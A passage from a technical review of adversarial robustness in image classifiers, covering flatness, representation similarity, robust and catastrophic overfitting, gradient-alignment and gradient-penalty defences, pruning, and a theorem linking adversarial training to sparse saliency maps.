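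$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]-\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The weight change v is random, and its size in each layer is limited in proportion to the size of that layer's weights. Without this scaling, a network could look flat merely because its weights are large. For each change, PGD searches for a new perturbation δ. Kim and colleagues used ten random changes per network, each limited in every layer to half the size of that layer's weights.

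Stutz and colleagues found a clear relation between flatness and good robust generalisation across their models, while Kim and colleagues conclude that flatness measures correlate poorly with the robust generalisation gap. Stutz and colleagues, however, plotted sharpness against the loss under attack rather than the gap. The 1,344 networks show a similar relation for test robust accuracy, which tends to be higher in flatter networks (τ = −0.42 for sharpness). Flatter networks also tend to have larger gaps, because networks with no robustness have sharp minima and no gap. Among networks with a low training loss under attack, the correlation between sharpness and the gap shrinks to −0.15.

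The correlation between worst-case sharpness and the gap depends on when training stops. Among networks that trained to the end and reached a low training loss under attack, sharper ones had smaller gaps, the opposite of what the theory predicts. With early stopping, the correlation was close to zero. Stutz and colleagues note that adversarial weight perturbation, a training method that steers towards flat minima, reduces the loss of robustness late in training but does not prevent it.

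### Similarity between networks

If resisting attack requires particular features, robust networks of different designs should learn similar ones. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, reported such convergence on ImageNet. They argue that comparing networks on photographs overstates their similarity. Fur and ears usually occur together, so a network that relies on fur and one that relies on ears will respond to the same photographs. To avoid this, they start from an unrelated image and reconstruct each photograph from one network's features, much as Engstrom and colleagues did. The reconstruction contains mainly the features that network uses, so a second network will respond to it as it would to the photograph only if it uses the same features. By this test, standard networks of different architectures are less similar than earlier work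 suggested, and similarity rises with robustness.

A common index for such comparisons is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}$$

R and R′ hold the two networks' last-layer features, with one row per image and the mean of each column removed. The index is 1 if the features differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if no feature of one network correlates with any feature of the other.

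*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with CKA and three other measures, using ℓ2 training budgets from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, all four measures increase with the budget. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four shows a significant increase in similarity on ordinary photographs. Similarity on the recovered images increases on all three datasets. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) supports this part of the claim for CIFAR-10, finding that even different architectures tend to ignore the same changes to an image after adversarial training.

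Klabunde and colleagues found that the predictions of two networks with the same budget agree on fewer photographs as the budget rises. Lower accuracy could explain some of this. If two networks make independent mistakes, both are right on about 56% of the images when each has 75% accuracy, but on only 36% when each has 60%. Lower accuracy cannot explain all of it, because the networks agreed more often after Klabunde and colleagues retrained their last layers on clean images, even though this lowered their accuracy. The retraining also made them somewhat less robust, in line with what Carletti and colleagues found.

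These studies rank networks by training budget, not by robust accuracy. Networks with similar features can also make different predictions. On ImageNet, three of the four measures showed pairs of robust networks to be more similar on images where their predictions differed than on images where they agreed.

### When robustness falls during training

Robust overfitting lets us compare a network with itself at two points in training, which avoids differences in architecture and data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that overfitting to the training images greatly reduces robustness on test images. They observed this on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and under both norms. No remedy they tried, such as regularisation or data augmentation, did significantly better on its own than early stopping.

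At least one pattern persists despite this decline. Su and colleagues found neural collapse on attacked training images, and this collapse can be complete even in a network with poor robustness to attacks on new images.

Catastrophic overfitting, which affects networks trained with a single attack step, is more abrupt. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to the weak attack used in training. In its example, accuracy under the one-step attack suddenly rises at around epoch 13, while accuracy under ten steps of PGD drops. In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under seven steps of PGD falls to almost zero after 19 epochs on CIFAR-10. The objective and the attack stay the same throughout, so training on adversarial examples cannot by itself guarantee the properties of a robust network.

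*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before the collapse, the one-step attack starts to produce a few examples that lower the loss instead of raising it. This can happen only if the loss curves so sharply that the gradient at the clean image gives the wrong direction for a full-sized step. According to *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), a network's outputs on one-step and multi-step attacks are nearly the same early in training and diverge rapidly once the collapse begins. Under training with seven-step PGD, the difference stays stable.

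The collapse also depends on the images. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, triggered it by adding features to the images that help to classify them but are not enough for robustness. The attack's starting point also affects whether the collapse occurs. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues report in *Make Some Noise* (2022) that Wong and colleagues prevented it by adding a random perturbation before the one-step attack, but that this fails at larger budgets. De Jorge and colleagues avoid the collapse at those budgets by using stronger noise and no longer clipping the result to the budget. The network with 43.21% robust accuracy and high-dimensional class regions comes from the same work by Wong and colleagues.

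Many of the 1,344 networks form pairs that differ in only one setting, which allows a broader check. The table gives the correlation between each measure and test robust accuracy within these pairs. The first column compares training with one and with ten attack steps, which includes cases of catastrophic overfitting. The second compares networks with and without early stopping, so it mixes both kinds of overfitting.

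| Measure | One or ten attack steps | With or without early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Output change under attack | −0.94 | −0.63 |
| Average-case sharpness | −0.82 | −0.66 |
| Input gradient on attacked images | −0.77 | −0.63 |
| Input gradient on clean images | −0.74 | −0.09 |
| Product of weight norms | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The top three measures track robustness in both columns, but all three require running PGD on the network. Output change nearly restates robust accuracy, since an attack that barely changes the outputs rarely changes the prediction. The input gradient on clean images and the product of weight norms can be computed without an attack. Both differ between one-step and ten-step networks, but neither distinguishes a network trained for too long from one whose training was stopped early.

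## Whether building in a pattern makes a model robust

Correlations across models don't show whether a pattern makes a network robust, so researchers have also built patterns into networks without adversarial training and then attacked those networks. The most thorough of these experiments control either the direction or the length of input gradients.

### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz and colleagues train on clean images only, but add a term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

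$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

Here f_c is the score for class c, and g(x, c) is a target gradient, a direction in which the image x should change to look more like class c. The cosine does not depend on length, so the added term does not directly shorten the gradients.

There is no correct target to copy, so they tried four sources. Three of them point from the image towards a representative of the class, with g(x, c) = r_c − x. The representative is either one arbitrary training image of that class, the average of all its training images, or the training image of that class closest to x. The fourth source is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. It estimates the direction in which a noisy image x_t becomes more probable, both in general and as a member of class c. The difference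 is the target:

$$\nabla\log p(c\mid x_t)=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c)-\nabla\log p(x_t)$$

A toy problem shows how alignment can help. The data form six groups along a line in the plane, alternating between two classes, with neighbouring groups about 45 units apart. Ordinary training reaches perfect accuracy, but PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 15 makes the network misclassify every test point. The data contain no information about how the score should change at right angles to the line, so the decision boundary can run close to the line. Nearest-image targets point along the line, so the added term suppresses the part of the gradient at right angles to it. Accuracy under the same attack rises to 75.5%.

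The table gives results in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the test.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 at 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Aligned to nearest images | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
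| Aligned to diffusion targets | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

All four kinds of alignment produce robustness, though less than adversarial training for the same norm. Raising λ made the gradients look more aligned and the networks more robust. However, at twice the usual ℓ2 budget, the network with diffusion targets is more accurate than the ℓ2-trained one (30.43% against 18.81%). The benefit is much smaller under ℓ∞, where the same network keeps only 1.92% accuracy at twice the usual budget, compared with 8.02% for the ℓ∞-trained network. Ganz and colleagues suggest this may be because the cosine is a Euclidean measure.

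Diffusion targets also give higher robust accuracy than adversarial training in settings where adversarial training does poorly. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, they give 43.53% robust accuracy under ℓ∞, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. With a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, they give 61.02% under ℓ2, compared with 42.99%. But the adversarially trained networks were trained without a diffusion model. A fairer baseline would have included synthetic images from one, which are known to improve adversarial training substantially.

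### What the targets bring with them

Taking the target gradients from a robust classifier would make the experiment circular. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) uses input gradients to transfer robustness from one network to another. If a student network matches both the scores and the gradients of a robust teacher at an image, they behave almost identically for small enough changes to that image. The student would then gain some of the teacher's robustness even if the gradients looked like noise. Ganz and colleagues exclude these targets because the targets rely on earlier adversarial training.

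Their diffusion targets also carry some tolerance to noise into the new network, much as randomised smoothing does. The targets use the gradient of p(c | x_t), the prediction of an ideal classifier for noisy images, and that classifier can use only features that survive the noise. Targets that point to class averages involve no classifier or noise, and they still give a ResNet-18 47.25% under ℓ2. They give the vision transformer only 13.73%, so most of its robustness depends on the diffusion model.

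It is also doubtful that the gradients help because people can recognise them. If a network matched the targets r_c − x in length as well as direction, at every possible image, its scores would have to be

$$f_c(x)=-\tfrac12\|x-r_c\|_2^2+\text{constant}$$

and, with equal constants, it would simply choose the class with the nearest representative. The gradient of the difference between two scores would be r_i − r_j for every image. An accuracy of about 80% shows that the trained networks do much more than this. But a single arbitrary picture per class works about as well as the class average, and a direction towards one particular truck has little to do with how a person would turn a given frog into a truck. The alignment term may help mainly by removing the noise-like part of the gradient. Smooth but meaningless targets would be a good control.

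### Saliency maps without robustness

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) used the edges of the image as a simpler target on the full ImageNet dataset, computing them as the squared horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. The saliency map of a standard Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, is strongest in flat regions and has a correlation of −0.45 with the edges, compared with +0.56 for an adversarially trained one.

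Aligning the class gradients with the edges raised the correlation to +0.61 and robust accuracy to 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 56.12% with adversarial training and 0% with standard training. This result, on a much harder dataset than CIFAR-10, supports the view that the direction of the gradient affects robustness causally.

Two variants of the experiment failed. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues aligned the loss gradient with the edges, training did not converge. When they aligned the saliency map itself, training converged and the map resembled the image, but the network was not robust. Its derivatives flipped between positive and negative from pixel to pixel, which the map hides because it uses their absolute values. For example, the derivatives (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) give the same map. If four neighbouring pixels brighten together by 0.1, the score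 changes by 0 in the first case and by 0.4 in the second. Neighbouring pixels in photographs mostly change together, so a network can have steep alternating derivatives without much effect on its predictions for clean images. An attacker can exploit these derivatives by changing each pixel in the direction of its derivative.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a more general reason for caution. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

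$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function h(x) to every class score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^{h(x)}, which cancels. The predictions, the loss and the loss gradient stay the same, but the gradient of each class score becomes ∇f_c(x) + ∇h(x), where h can be any differentiable function.

Suppose a network's scores for two classes have gradients of (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) at two pixels. Adding a function with the gradient (5, 0) to both scores changes these to (5.1, −0.1) and (4.9, 0.1). Both saliency maps now highlight the first pixel, but the difference between the gradients is still (0.2, −0.2), and the boundary between the classes depends only on this difference. One could therefore make a fragile network's saliency maps look like the photograph, or a robust network's maps look like noise, without changing how well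 either resists attack.

This affects the evidence for aligned gradients unevenly. Etmann and colleagues' alignment score uses the gradient of a single class score, so adding h can change it freely. Their bound on the distance to the decision boundary uses the difference between two class scores, which h cannot affect. h also cannot affect the loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues displayed. The edge experiment uses the same target for every class, so a network could in principle match it through a shared function alone and gain no robustness. The network's robust accuracy of 35.02% shows that it did more than this. Its loss gradient also correlates with the edges (+0.39), though less closely than the adversarially trained network's does (+0.57).

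The diffusion targets limit this workaround, because subtracting ∇log p(x_t) removes the part that all classes share. Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why saliency maps look informative if they could look like anything. They treat the classifier's scores as a rough model of how probable each image is within each class, and suspect that ordinary training happens to bring this model close to the true distribution of images. In their experiments, training that improves this fit gives clearer gradients. They conjecture that such training may have effects similar to adversarial training, but do not test this.

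Loss gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness either. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that two networks can have nearly the same loss but very different loss gradients. For example, adding 0.001·sin(10,000u) to one class score, where u is a pixel value, changes that score by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by 10. Such ripples are possible, though ordinary training need not produce them. Still, a recognisable saliency map is at most a hint of robustness, and testing for robustness requires an attack.

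### Small input gradients

The other experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues limits the length of the loss gradient:

$$0.8\,L(x,y)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1$$

The budget ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of the colour values. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute derivatives. It suits an ℓ∞ attacker because, if the loss were perfectly linear, the attacker could raise it by exactly ε times this sum. In publicly available base-size Swin Transformers, the sum averages 3,892 after standard training and 37 after adversarial training.

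The penalty needs no attack during training, but it requires differentiating through the gradient. One batch takes 1.85 seconds, compared with 0.75 for standard training and 2.94 for adversarial training with three PGD steps. The table compares the resulting Swin Transformers on ImageNet, again in percent and under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ at 1/255 | ℓ∞ at 2/255 | ℓ∞ at 4/255 |
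|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At 4/255, the penalty achieves about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. A stronger penalty raises robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowers clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a smaller convolutional network reaches 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training, though Bai and colleagues obtained a stronger baseline of 46.58% with a similar network.

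A method that shrinks gradients could easily cause gradient masking, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested for it. Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack raised the attack's success by 0.02 points, and adding attacks with other losses raised it by 0.08. The penalised network had 63.59% accuracy on adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% on examples made directly on the penalised network. If the penalised network's gradients were misleading, the examples made on the other network should have been more effective. Accuracy also falls smoothly to zero as the attack budget grows. These results make masking an unlikely explanation.

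Earlier gradient penalties had given much weaker results on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace much of the difference to the activation function. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, which curve smoothly where a ReLU has a sharp corner. After a short adjustment, they trained each version with both methods.

| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
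|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

The choice of activation hardly matters for adversarial training, but it determines whether the penalty works. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps where the pieces meet. A small change to the weights can move an image into another piece and abruptly change the penalty, and the derivative used in training doesn't capture this. The ReLU network reached a clean accuracy of only 16.94%, so the training itself failed, and the experiment doesn't test whether a ReLU network with small gradients would be robust. Even with smooth activations, training can collapse if the initial learning rate is too high or the optimiser doesn't adapt its step sizes.

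The penalty shortens gradients about a hundredfold compared with standard training. A drop that large can greatly affect robustness even if the smaller differences among robust networks have little effect. This may explain why the penalty succeeded although gradient length barely correlated with robust accuracy across Kim and colleagues' 1,344 networks.

Gradient length at the clean images does not explain the remaining gap either, because the penalised and adversarially trained Swin Transformers both have an average Euclidean gradient length of 0.31. But the gradient grows faster in the penalised network along the path of a PGD attack. Its loss is lower than the adversarially trained network's very close to the clean image, but higher further away. The penalty acts only at the clean image, which is consistent with the gap in robust accuracy widening from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 4.54 points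 at 4/255.

Penalising the gradients' length also changes their direction. The penalised network's saliency maps correlate with the edges at +0.56, the same as after adversarial training, though the penalty does not involve edges. This makes it hard to say how much of the robustness comes from the gradients' shortness and how much from their alignment with edges. At least one difference in the gradients appears incidental. Adversarially trained networks have unusually small derivatives in the green colour channel, but doubling the penalty on that channel slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

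### Alignment in several layers

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, extend alignment to the hidden layers. For each chosen layer, they reward a high cosine between the layer's activations F_i and the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations:

$$L+\sum_i\beta_i\left(1-\frac{F_i\cdot\nabla_{F_i}L}{\|F_i\|\,\|\nabla_{F_i}L\|}\right)$$

Perfect alignment at the input would make the loss gradient parallel to the image. Small perturbations at right angles to the image would then barely change the loss. Lin and colleagues argue that the remaining perturbations, along the image, only strengthen or weaken existing features and do little harm. But an attacker limited to ℓ2 perturbations of size ε can raise an approximately linear loss by ε times the gradient's length, whichever way the gradient points. Alignment alone therefore does not limit the damage, except for a linear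 classifier without a constant term, the special case of Etmann and colleagues' formula.

They tested a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, applying the term to the first three layers, and counted only images that all the compared networks classify correctly. Some of the accuracies under attack are below, in percent. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and its targeted form pushes the image towards particular wrong classes.

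| Attack | Standard | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28 | 24.62 | 74.57 |
| APGD | 0.12 | 42.52 | 57.82 |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00 | 28.04 | 19.35 |
| Square Attack | 8.13 | 27.90 | 57.25 |
| AutoAttack | 86.34 | 87.53 | 86.54 |

The AutoAttack row can't be right. AutoAttack includes APGD, which alone reduces the standard network's accuracy to 0.12%, so a correct run could not leave it at 86.34%. The other results point towards gradient masking in DeepDefense. Square Attack uses no gradients and should normally be weaker than PGD, yet it fools DeepDefense more often. The targeted attack lowers DeepDefense's accuracy to 19.35%, below the adversarially trained network's 28.04%. Comparisons between rows need some care, since the adversarially trained network does much worse under PGD than under APGD, which suggests that the attacks had different settings.

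The pattern also generalises poorly. The average cosine in the three layers is about 0.94 on training images but only about 0.5 on test images. DeepDefense may provide some robustness, since 19.35% is well above zero, but these experiments do not support the claim that it outperforms adversarial training.

### Sparsity by pruning

Pruning imposes sparsity by removing connections from a network. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, first analyse a linear classifier with two equally common classes and the same accuracy t on each. With μ₊ and μ₋ as the average correctly classified images of the two classes, they show that

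$$r_2=\frac t2\cdot\frac{w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\|w\|_2}\qquad\qquad r_\infty\le\frac t2\cdot\frac{w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\varepsilon\|w\|_1}$$

Here r₂ is the average Euclidean distance to the boundary, counting misclassified images as zero, and r∞ is the accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have Euclidean length 1, so an ℓ2 attack shifts their scores equally. Their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 2, so an ℓ∞ attack shifts the second score twice as far. Sparsity can therefore help a linear classifier under ℓ∞ but has no direct benefit under ℓ2. But the ℓ∞ formula gives only an upper limit, and a sparse classifier can fall far below it.

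For deep ReLU networks, Guo and colleagues prove that randomly removing more weights lowers an upper limit on how fast the difference between two class scores can change, under both norms. Slower change makes a network more robust only if the difference at the clean image stays as large, which the theorem doesn't cover. For example, removing every weight would keep the scores constant, but the network could no longer classify images. The theorem also applies to random removal without retraining, whereas practical methods usually choose which weights to remove and then retrain.

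In Guo and colleagues' experiments, moderate sparsity made deep networks more robust under both norms, but excessive pruning made them more fragile. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the same reversal and gives fewer than 5% non-zero parameters as an example of excessive pruning. Guo and colleagues also mention two contemporary studies of pruning that reached opposite conclusions. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner still found contradictory results in their review in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023).

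Some of the conflict may come from comparing experiments that test different things. Pruning a standard network tests whether sparsity produces robustness. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) combines pruning with adversarial training, which tests whether a network can stay robust with fewer weights. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) also adds sparsity to adversarial training, and reports a much smaller robust generalisation gap with competitive robust accuracy. This is evidence that sparsity limits overfitting, but a network can overfit less without being more robust. Larger networks also tend to be more robust, so pruning may help robustness in one way but hurt it by reducing capacity.

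### Flatness

Tests of flatness have the same limitation. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced a method that perturbs the weights as well as the images during training:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v\in V}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The set V limits the weight change v in each layer in proportion to the size of that layer's weights. Training then favours flat minima, where nearby weights also have a low loss under attack. The inner maximisation over δ is ordinary adversarial training, so any gain shows only that flatness can improve a network that is already being trained to resist attacks.

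*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that this gain comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting. Small weight perturbations somewhat improve the best robust accuracy reached during training, but large ones reduce it considerably. The paper suggests that resisting large perturbations uses up the model's capacity. More flatness is therefore not always better, even in adversarial training. A direct test would perturb the weights while training only on clean images.

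### Sorting the patterns

The patterns that have produced robustness under AutoAttack all concern the input gradient. This may be because the gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in the image, so constraining it is close to requiring robustness directly. Patterns in the weights and activations are less directly connected to that response, and building them in has worked less well.

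| Result when imposed | Pattern | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Short loss gradients | 51.58%, against 56.12% for adversarial training (ImageNet, ℓ∞) |
| Robustness | Class gradients aligned with diffusion targets | 55.39%, against 60.82% (CIFAR-10, ℓ2) |
| Robustness | Class gradients aligned with edges | 35.02%, against 56.12% (ImageNet, ℓ∞) |
| Unclear | Alignment in several layers | Signs of gradient masking |
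| Unclear | Sparse or low-rank weights | Conflicting pruning results; nuclear-norm and sparsity penalties faced only gradient-based attacks |
| Unclear | Smooth first-layer filters | Small gain under PGD, possibly from a stalled attack |
| No robustness | Hand-built features of robust digit classifiers | PGD succeeded on every test image |
| No robustness | Edge-like saliency maps, ignoring sign | Derivatives flipped sign between pixels |
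| No robustness | Neural collapse on clean images | Standard networks have it and still fail |
| Tested only alongside adversarial training | Flat minima, clustering of similar classes | Modest gains |
| Apparently never tested | Low-dimensional class regions, varied filter shapes, dense and redundant feature maps | None |

A thought experiment can replace part of the missing test for redundant feature maps. Suppose every hidden channel of a standard network is copied, and the weights leading out of each copy and its original are halved. Every feature map then has an exact duplicate, but the network computes the same function and is just as easy to attack. Adding channels that are always active but whose outputs are unused would likewise create dense maps without changing the function. Neither pattern is therefore sufficient for robustness, though a network that learns them during adversarial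 training may still be using them.

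## The explanation from gradient penalties

One explanation for the patterns is based on input gradients, which also gave the clearest gains when researchers built patterns into networks. Adversarial training acts roughly like ordinary training with an added penalty on the input gradient, and the attacker's norm determines which gradients the penalty favours.

### The cost of an attack on a linear classifier

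A linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, computes the score w·x + b. Its margin on an image is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, the attacker does most harm by moving every pixel value by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. Pixel i then costs the classifier ε|w_i|, and the costs add up:

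$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

Adversarial training under ℓ∞ therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights. For an attacker limited by another norm, the dual norm of w replaces this sum:

$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le1}w\cdot\delta$$

The dual norm is the most that a perturbation of length 1 can change the score. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

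Suppose one classifier uses a single feature of value 1 with weight 1, and another uses 100 features of value 0.1, each with weight 0.1. The table compares them under attacks with a budget of 0.1.

| | One strong feature | 100 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Clean margin | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 norm of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ1 norm of the weights | 1 | 10 |
| Margin under an ℓ2 attack | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Margin under an ℓ∞ attack | 0.9 | 0 |

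The ℓ∞ attacker can erase all 100 weak features at once because the budget applies to each feature separately. The ℓ2 attacker has to split the budget among them, so it can lower each by only 0.01. Unlike training against ℓ2 attacks, training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favours a few strong features over many weak ones.

### From weights to input gradients

The gradient of a linear classifier's score is w at every image. A deep network has a different gradient at each image, but it is nearly linear in a small enough region around it. Within that region, the worst-case loss is approximately

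$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_*$$

Under ℓ∞, the last term is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, the same quantity that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised directly as a defence.

The approximation fails when the loss is strongly nonlinear within the attacker's budget. Suppose a unit in the network computes ReLU(u − 0.02), where u is a pixel value that is 0 in the clean image. The derivative there is zero, so the unit adds nothing to the penalty. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can raise the unit's output to 0.011. Catastrophic overfitting is a severe case of this failure, in which the loss becomes too nonlinear for the one-step attack used in training to work.

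A network can also lower the penalty without changing which pixels matter. As it becomes more confident, its loss gradient shrinks, but the relative sizes of the derivatives stay the same.

### A theorem on sparse gradients

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, avoid the linear approximation by starting from an exact identity. Take two classes labelled 0 and 1, a classifier f with outputs between 0 and 1, and the loss |f(x) − y|. For an image of class 0, the loss is f(x), and an attack raises it to the largest value of f within the budget. The worst-case loss is therefore the clean loss plus the largest possible rise in f. For an image of class 1, it is the clean loss plus the largest possible drop. Averaged over all images, the worst-case loss equals R(f) + ε TV_ε(f), where R(f) is the expected clean loss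 and

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)=\int\frac{\sup_{B_\varepsilon(x)}f-f(x)}{\varepsilon}\,\mu_0(x)\,dx+\int\frac{f(x)-\inf_{B_\varepsilon(x)}f}{\varepsilon}\,\mu_1(x)\,dx$$

Bungert and colleagues established this equivalence in 2023. Here B_ε(x) is the set of images within the budget of x, and μ₀ and μ₁ describe how often each image occurs with each label. The nonlocal total variation TV_ε measures how steeply f changes across the budget. As ε shrinks to zero, both fractions approach the dual norm of the gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖∗.

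With the usual cross-entropy loss, the two sides are no longer equal. Lunk and colleagues then study the sum of clean loss and total variation in its own right, as a substitute for adversarial training that resembles TRADES. They add weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, and minimise

$$\widehat R_n(f_\theta)+\varepsilon_n\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_{\varepsilon_n}(f_\theta)+\lambda_nR_{\mathrm{WD}}(\theta)$$

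The hats mark averages over n training images. The network has one hidden layer of m_n ReLU units and separates two classes.

The theorem assumes that the loss changes at a limited rate with the score and that constant classifiers do worse than the best possible one. It also assumes that both classes have continuous densities, that every image in the domain has a positive probability density, and that some very wide network of this type attains the lowest possible expected loss. The number of images and the width then grow without limit, while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero so that

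$$\frac{\log^{3/2}(n)}{\varepsilon_n\sqrt n}+\frac1{\varepsilon_n\sqrt{m_n}}\to0,\qquad\frac{\lambda_n}{\varepsilon_n}\to\alpha$$

with α positive and finite. Under these conditions, a subsequence of the minimisers converges to a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss on clean images. Among all classifiers with that loss, the limit also has the smallest value of

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,\big(\mu_0(x)+\mu_1(x)\big)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

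The last term, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight decay penalty with which an infinitely wide network can represent f. For a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attack, the whole expression is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. For other classifiers, the first term is the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. Penalties on the ℓ1 norm tend to produce vectors with few large entries, which is the proposed explanation for sparse saliency maps after ℓ∞ training.

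In the limit, then, adversarial training selects among equally accurate classifiers. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square, where both labels are equally likely in a smaller square at the centre. All decision boundaries through the centre are equally accurate. Standard training produces one that oscillates wildly. Under ℓ∞, adversarial training and the substitute objective produce boundaries with stretches parallel to the axes, along which the gradient involves only one of the two coordinates. Under ℓ2, the boundaries are also short and simple, but run roughly diagonally.

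### How much the theorem covers

The penalty can act as a tie-breaker only when several functions tie for the lowest expected loss, which the theorem's assumptions rarely allow. Cross-entropy is strictly convex in the score, so when every image in the domain can occur, only one function attains the lowest expected loss. Training against ℓ∞ attacks and training against ℓ2 attacks then have the same limit, even though their penalties use different dual norms. With the loss |f(x) − y|, ties exist only where both classes are exactly equally likely, as they are by design in the central square. At a fixed budget, training balances the penalty against the loss, so the penalty can shape the gradient even without ties, but the theorem does not cover that case.

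CIFAR-10 is also far from this limit. Lunk and colleagues give ε_n = n^(−1/3) as one choice that meets the conditions. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this is about 0.027, close to the usual budget of 8/255. But the first term that has to vanish is then about 5.9, and it drops below 1 only when n exceeds 20 trillion. These conditions are sufficient for the proof but may be stricter than necessary, so the limit could still describe smaller datasets.

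The theorem also applies only to networks whose objective comes within a vanishing distance of the global minimum, and it does not establish whether gradient descent finds such networks. Lunk and colleagues expect the result to extend to several classes and to deep residual networks, but have not proved either extension. They also expect adversarial training in its original form to involve a similar penalty, but on the gradient of the loss instead of the score.

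### Measured sparsity

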